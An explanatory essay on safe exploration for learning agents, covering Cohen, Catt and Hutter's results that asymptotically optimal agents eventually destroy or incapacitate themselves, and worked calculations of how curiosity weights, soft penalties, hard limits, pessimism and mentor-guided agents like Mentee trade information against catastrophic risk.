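A delivery robot that is learning its way around a building may fall down the stairs. In a simulator, the program puts the robot back at the top and starts a new episode, so the robot loses at most one episode's reward. Kandemir and Çelikok's regret bounds are for agents that get this fresh start. A real robot that could collect 5 units of reward a day for 10,000 days loses all 50,000 if it breaks beyond repair on the first day. Li and colleagues' bound also leaves out this kind of loss, because none of their agent's queries restricts what it can do later.

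In a 2016 paper on practical problems in AI safety, Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed *safe exploration*, the problem of learning about an environment without doing serious damage. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming environments are *ergodic*, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue that this assumption may have misled researchers, because algorithms that rely on it ignore the possibility of catastrophic failure.

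Without the assumption that mistakes can be undone, researchers need another standard of success. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of some class, its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if this holds on average over time, so it may keep making bad mistakes as long as they become rarer.

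Both standards compare the agent with other policies starting from its current state. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that has walked into an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. The broken robot at the foot of the stairs earns nothing, but no other policy would earn anything from there either, so its shortfall is zero.

### An agent that has to try everything

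*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq meets the strong standard in every *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted over time.

Inq gives some prior probability to every computable environment. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. It also considers "expeditions", which are courses of action that should reveal as much as possible about which environment it is in. The probability that it takes the next action of an expedition lasting *m* steps is

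$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,I\Big\}$$

where *I* is the information the whole expedition should yield and η is a constant. The first term caps the probability at 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for two steps and 1/36 for three. Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, so it has to choose at random to continue at every step.

Expected free energy counts information toward a plan's score, while Inq uses it to set how often the agent explores. Inq's prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of exploring approaches zero. An agent can still keep exploring forever under that condition. For example, one that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* will explore about 10 times in its first 10,000 steps and about 14 times in its first million, and will never stop for good.

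In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved that this persistence is dangerous. Suppose a switch destroys the robot one time in a hundred, and the robot presses it ten times, survives and never presses it again. A second environment could behave identically until the eleventh press and then give the highest possible reward forever. The robot can't tell the two apart, so it would stop after ten presses there too and miss those rewards. That would break its guarantee, which covers both environments. So the robot has to keep pressing the switch from time to time, and its chance of surviving 500 presses is below 1%.

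The same argument works for any finite sequence of actions in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes *inaccessible*, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents.

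The theorem assumes that the guarantee covers all computable environments and that the true environment contains no "heaven", where the agent could earn nearly the maximum reward forever. According to Cohen and colleagues, the existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, face the same outcome even if a heaven exists.

The theorem gives no time bound, so a robot could be taken out of service long before its exploration destroys it. "Incapacitated" may also sound worse than it is. Cohen and colleagues chose the word because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom to become unable to destroy itself. But a robot in a small, well-fenced warehouse might be unable to destroy itself and still do its whole job.

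### Does this apply to expected free energy?

The theorem applies only to agents with the guarantee, which many agents lack. Lattimore and Hutter report Laurent Orseau's 2010 proof that no Bayesian reward maximiser with a fixed prior is even weakly optimal in all computable environments, because such an agent may stop exploring.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives half a unit of reward. A second button gives nothing until some unknown moment and one unit per press after that, but there is a 50% chance that the moment never comes. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button at the start has an average value of 0.59 per step, compared with 0.50 for ignoring it. If the agent presses it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the button will never give a reward. Another press then has an average value of at most 0.46, so the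 agent never tries again.

Curiosity wouldn't necessarily change this. Another press would yield at most 0.055 nats and lose more than 0.4 units of reward on balance, so an agent with the curiosity weight λ at 1 would stop too. The theorem also doesn't imply that Kandemir and Çelikok's greedy novelty-seeking agent will try everything, because that agent can give up on the best action and so lacks the guarantee. The agent still isn't safe, because it may fall down the stairs on its first day, before its curiosity has faded.

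An agent that chooses by softmax may end up trying everything for a different reason. As long as the scores of its plans stay within a fixed range, it has at least a fixed, nonzero chance of choosing any given destructive sequence of actions whenever that sequence is available. If such opportunities keep arising, the agent will eventually destroy itself, even if it has learned exactly which actions are destructive.

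A strong preference against falling down the stairs can delay a deliberate fall almost indefinitely. With a precision of 1, an agent that scores falling 10 nats worse than walking past the stairs is about 22,000 times as likely to walk past. If the difference is 1,000 nats, the probability of a deliberate fall is too small to matter in any real robot's lifetime. But this protects the robot only from dangers it knows about.

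### The case that these agents are cautious

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that expected free energy makes agents careful. Their argument uses the form of expected free energy that adds risk and ambiguity. The risk term steers the agent away from outcomes that have a low probability under its preferences. The ambiguity term makes it look for observations that reveal what is going on, so it can judge the risk better. For example, an AI assistant might ask clarifying questions before starting on a request.

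Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes active inference agents whose beliefs and preferences a language model expresses in ordinary sentences. Wen describes the drive to minimise surprise as a "natural" form of risk aversion and contrasts it with reinforcement learning, where agents may explore unsafely while pursuing a badly specified reward.

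Both papers offer arguments but don't demonstrate safe exploration in a dangerous environment. Da Costa and colleagues call their discussion of alignment "necessarily conceptual" because it depends on agents that can model other agents' minds, and nobody has developed such agents yet. Wen proposes experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids. A wrong answer does no lasting damage there, so success would be little evidence that an agent can avoid irreversible mistakes.

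The assistant in the example is safe because asking a question is harmless. A robot trying to find out whether ice will hold its weight may have no harmless way to do so. Da Costa and colleagues write that in an unfamiliar environment the drive to reduce ambiguity dominates at first, until the agent knows enough to minimise risk. If exploring is itself dangerous, the agent therefore explores most when it knows least about the dangers.

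An agent can also avoid ambiguity without avoiding danger. A cliff edge on a clear day has very little ambiguity, and a robot faces none at all if its broken camera returns only black images.

The frozen-lake agent whose only preference was to avoid the hole never fell in, which is small-scale evidence of caution. But its model already identified the two squares that might be dangerous.

### How much danger a nat will buy

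A short calculation shows how cautious an agent's preferences make it. Suppose a plan should yield *I* nats of information but has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The agent's log-preference for the catastrophe is *C* nats lower than for an ordinary outcome. If the alternative is safe and uninformative, an agent with λ at 1 chooses the risky plan when

$$I-pC>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{I}{C}$$

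Finding out which of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses is true yields 6.9 nats of information. To find out, the agent will accept up to a 69% chance of catastrophe if *C* is 10, and up to 0.69% if *C* is 1,000. Log-preferences in published simulations are often small. The mouse in the T-maze valued choosing the wrong arm at −6 nats, so it would have accepted guaranteed failure in exchange for more than 6 nats of information.

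A greedy agent that is learning about something fixed also has a limit over its whole lifetime. Suppose a safe alternative is always available and the agent scores one step at a time. It then accepts a risk *p_t* for the sake of information only if *p_t* is at most λ*I_t*/*C*. The total information can't exceed the initial entropy *H*₀ on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t p_t\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\lambda H_0}{C}$$

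The chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed this total. An agent with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, *C* at 1,000 nats and λ at 1 therefore has at most a 0.69% chance of ever destroying itself out of curiosity, however long it runs. To reduce this limit to one in a million, the designer would need to set *C* to 6.9 million nats. The limit doesn't cover any further risks the agent takes in pursuit of reward.

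The limit disappears if the information never runs out. The door that leads at random to one of eight rooms offers 2.1 nats on every visit. With *C* at 1,000, the agent would accept a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each time. Over 1,000 visits, the chance of catastrophe would be about 88%.

Curiosity about the danger itself is rarely a problem. Suppose the robot considers every probability of the ice breaking equally likely. Stepping on the ice would provide 0.19 nats of information about this probability, with a 50% chance of falling through, so the robot refuses if *C* is more than about 0.4. The threshold is almost the same if the robot initially expects the ice to break about once in 1,000 steps and is about as unsure as if it had seen the ice hold 998 times. The robot has a stronger incentive to take the risk when there is something interesting on the other side of the lake.

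All these limits depend on the agent's own estimate of *p*. If it underestimates every danger tenfold, its lifetime limit rises from 0.69% to 6.9%. If its model doesn't include the possibility that ice breaks, its estimate is zero, and it will cross the lake to gain a hundredth of a nat. Increasing *C* to a billion makes no difference, because the agent multiplies *C* by zero. A broader model leaves out fewer dangers but also gives the agent more to be curious about.

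A designer might try to rule out a catastrophe by giving it a preference of exactly zero. Its log-preference is then minus infinity, so any plan that could cause it scores infinitely badly. But many models give every outcome at least a tiny probability. All plans then score equally badly, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

### A sensor limit as a penalty

The plume-monitoring experiment by Li and colleagues shows what happens when a designer writes a limit into the preferences. A simulated agent took measurements in a field of 100 by 100 units to learn about a drifting chemical. Its sensor counted particles and could become saturated if it received too many. The agent chose each measuring point *x* by maximising

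$$\lambda\,I(x)-P(\text{reading above the limit}\mid x)$$

In one task, the agent had to locate the source among 400 possible positions. In another, it knew the source and had to identify the wind from 400 possibilities. Both tasks had a sensor limit of 60 particles per second. In the hardest task, six sources were close together and the agent had to work out which were active, with a sensor limit of 30 particles per second.

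The readings were less informative in the harder tasks, so the agent needed a larger λ to learn well. If λ was too large, its estimates got worse again. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value and raising it only if the information term stays small. They discuss estimation error but not how many readings exceeded the limit.

This limit is soft because the penalty can never exceed 1. With λ at 1, the agent will accept certain saturation for a reading that yields more than 1 extra nat. The agent can always measure far from the plume, where saturation is very unlikely, so the lifetime calculation applies here too. On average over the 400 hypotheses, the agent should exceed the limit at most about 6λ times, so raising λ to help it learn also raises the number of times it may exceed the limit.

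A few saturated readings may be acceptable, since a saturated sensor can be used again. Six violations would be far too many if each one destroyed the sensor. Li and colleagues warn users not to treat their theoretical guarantees as blanket assurances of safety.

*Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to more general problems. A designer can include safety requirements in the agent's cost function, as penalties or as part of a weighted total. The paper also introduces a scheduler that adjusts λ during a run. The scheduler calculates the ratio of expected cost to information for each available query and sets λ in proportion to a typical ratio. It then lowers λ as the agent's uncertainty falls.

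The scheduler made the agent less sensitive to its settings in three monitoring tasks. With the scheduler, the agent came within 5% of the best result in 44% of the settings tested, compared with 20% for a fixed λ. The best fixed λ was 5 in one task and 0 in another, where mistakes in certain areas were especially serious.

But when the costs are safety penalties, the scheduler can cancel the effect of raising them. If a designer doubles every penalty, the typical ratio doubles and so does λ. Both parts of every query's score are then twice as large, so the agent makes the same choices as before. Raising the penalties makes the agent more careful only once λ reaches the maximum the designer has set.

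In this framework, even a rule that sounds absolute can become a penalty. Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. Da Costa and colleagues sketch the law mathematically as a preference distribution in which probability falls exponentially as harm rises. Each extra unit of harm adds a fixed number of nats to expected free energy, and enough expected information gain could outweigh this penalty. Da Costa and colleagues offer the laws as an illustration and don't claim that they would work in practice.

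### Limits that information can't outweigh

A hard limit removes dangerous options before the agent compares the rest. Suppose a plan offers 6.9 nats of information and carries a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe with *C* at 1,000. The information outweighs the expected penalty by 1.9 nats, so an agent with only a soft penalty would go ahead. A rule against any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would exclude this one, however much information it offered.

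Such a rule needs to cover the agent's whole life. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk 1,000 times has a 63% chance of catastrophe, compared with 0.69% for an agent learning about something fixed under the soft penalty. A designer can avoid this by giving the agent a total risk budget and subtracting each risk it takes.

*Constrained policy optimisation*, a reinforcement learning method, seeks to maximise reward while keeping a policy's expected cost within a limit. The limit applies to an average, so if a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, a policy that causes one catastrophe every hundred episodes is acceptable. The method also has to estimate costs from experience, which is little help if the first accident is irreversible.

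*Safe Bayesian optimisation* is better suited to that problem. It starts from settings already known to be safe and tries a new one only if its model predicts with high confidence that it is safe too. This can prevent any mistakes with high probability, but it relies on similar settings having similar results. That assumption is reasonable for oven temperature but fails at the edge of a cliff, where one more step can cause a fall.

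In their review of safe exploration, Cohen and colleagues describe methods that apply similar ideas to moving agents. Some agents take only actions that probably lead to states like those they have already seen, while others take only actions they could probably reverse. The second rule would keep the delivery robot off the stairs if its model correctly predicted that it couldn't climb back up. It would also rule out useful irreversible actions, such as handing over a parcel.

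Another approach is pessimism, in which the agent keeps a range of plausible models and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result for it. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a bridge is safe, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge collapses once in every 100 crossings. With *C* at 1,000, the average penalty for crossing is 1 nat and the worst-case penalty is 10. If crossing offers 5 nats of information, an agent that minimises expected free energy crosses and a pessimistic agent does not. Pessimism protects the agent only if at least one of its models includes the danger, and an agent whose models include a possible disaster for every action may do nothing.

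### Letting someone else explore

An agent can leave exploration to someone who knows the environment better, instead of estimating danger itself. Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, called Mentee. When it explores, it lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose the action. It is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the actions it believes will earn the most reward.

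If Mentee's prior includes both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, the probability that it hands control to the mentor provably falls to zero, and it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Mentee doesn't need to recognise danger while it explores, as long as the mentor avoids that danger. But the proof doesn't cover safety when Mentee acts for itself, and a wrong belief could still lead it into a trap while it is pursuing reward.

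Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. About one in five squares was a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor, Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in only about 7% of steps.

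An agent that minimised expected free energy would probably behave differently on this grid. Each agent initially assigned equal probabilities to an unexplored square being empty, a wall, a reward or a trap. Finding out which it was would yield at most 1.39 nats of information. If one unit of reward counts as one nat, a 25% chance of a trap is an expected loss of 7.5 nats in the first step alone. With λ at 1, the agent would not enter an unexplored square for the sake of information. It would stay out of the traps, but it might never find a reward, since the nearest was at least five moves away.

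If this agent could ask about a square, it would get the same information without the risk. It would ask rather than walk in as long as the penalty for asking was at most *pC* nats. But if it believed the square was safe, *p* would be zero, and any penalty for asking, however small, would make it walk in without asking. Mentee avoids this problem because it hands over control whenever there is enough to learn, even if it sees no danger.

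Other methods let a human block an agent's actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the human can recognise dangerous actions as they arise, because it interferes less with the agent. But in a complicated environment, a mentor may stay safe by never doing anything strange, and may not recognise danger in an unfamiliar sequence of actions that the agent proposes.

A designer can combine any of these limits with expected free energy by removing forbidden plans before the agent scores the rest. Softmax then gives those plans a probability of exactly zero, which no finite penalty can do. If the agent uses its own model to decide which plans to remove, it will still keep plans whose dangers the model leaves out. A list written by the designer doesn't depend on the agent's model, but it has to include every route to the same accident. If the list forbids only the stairs,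 for example, a robot may still roll down the loading ramp.
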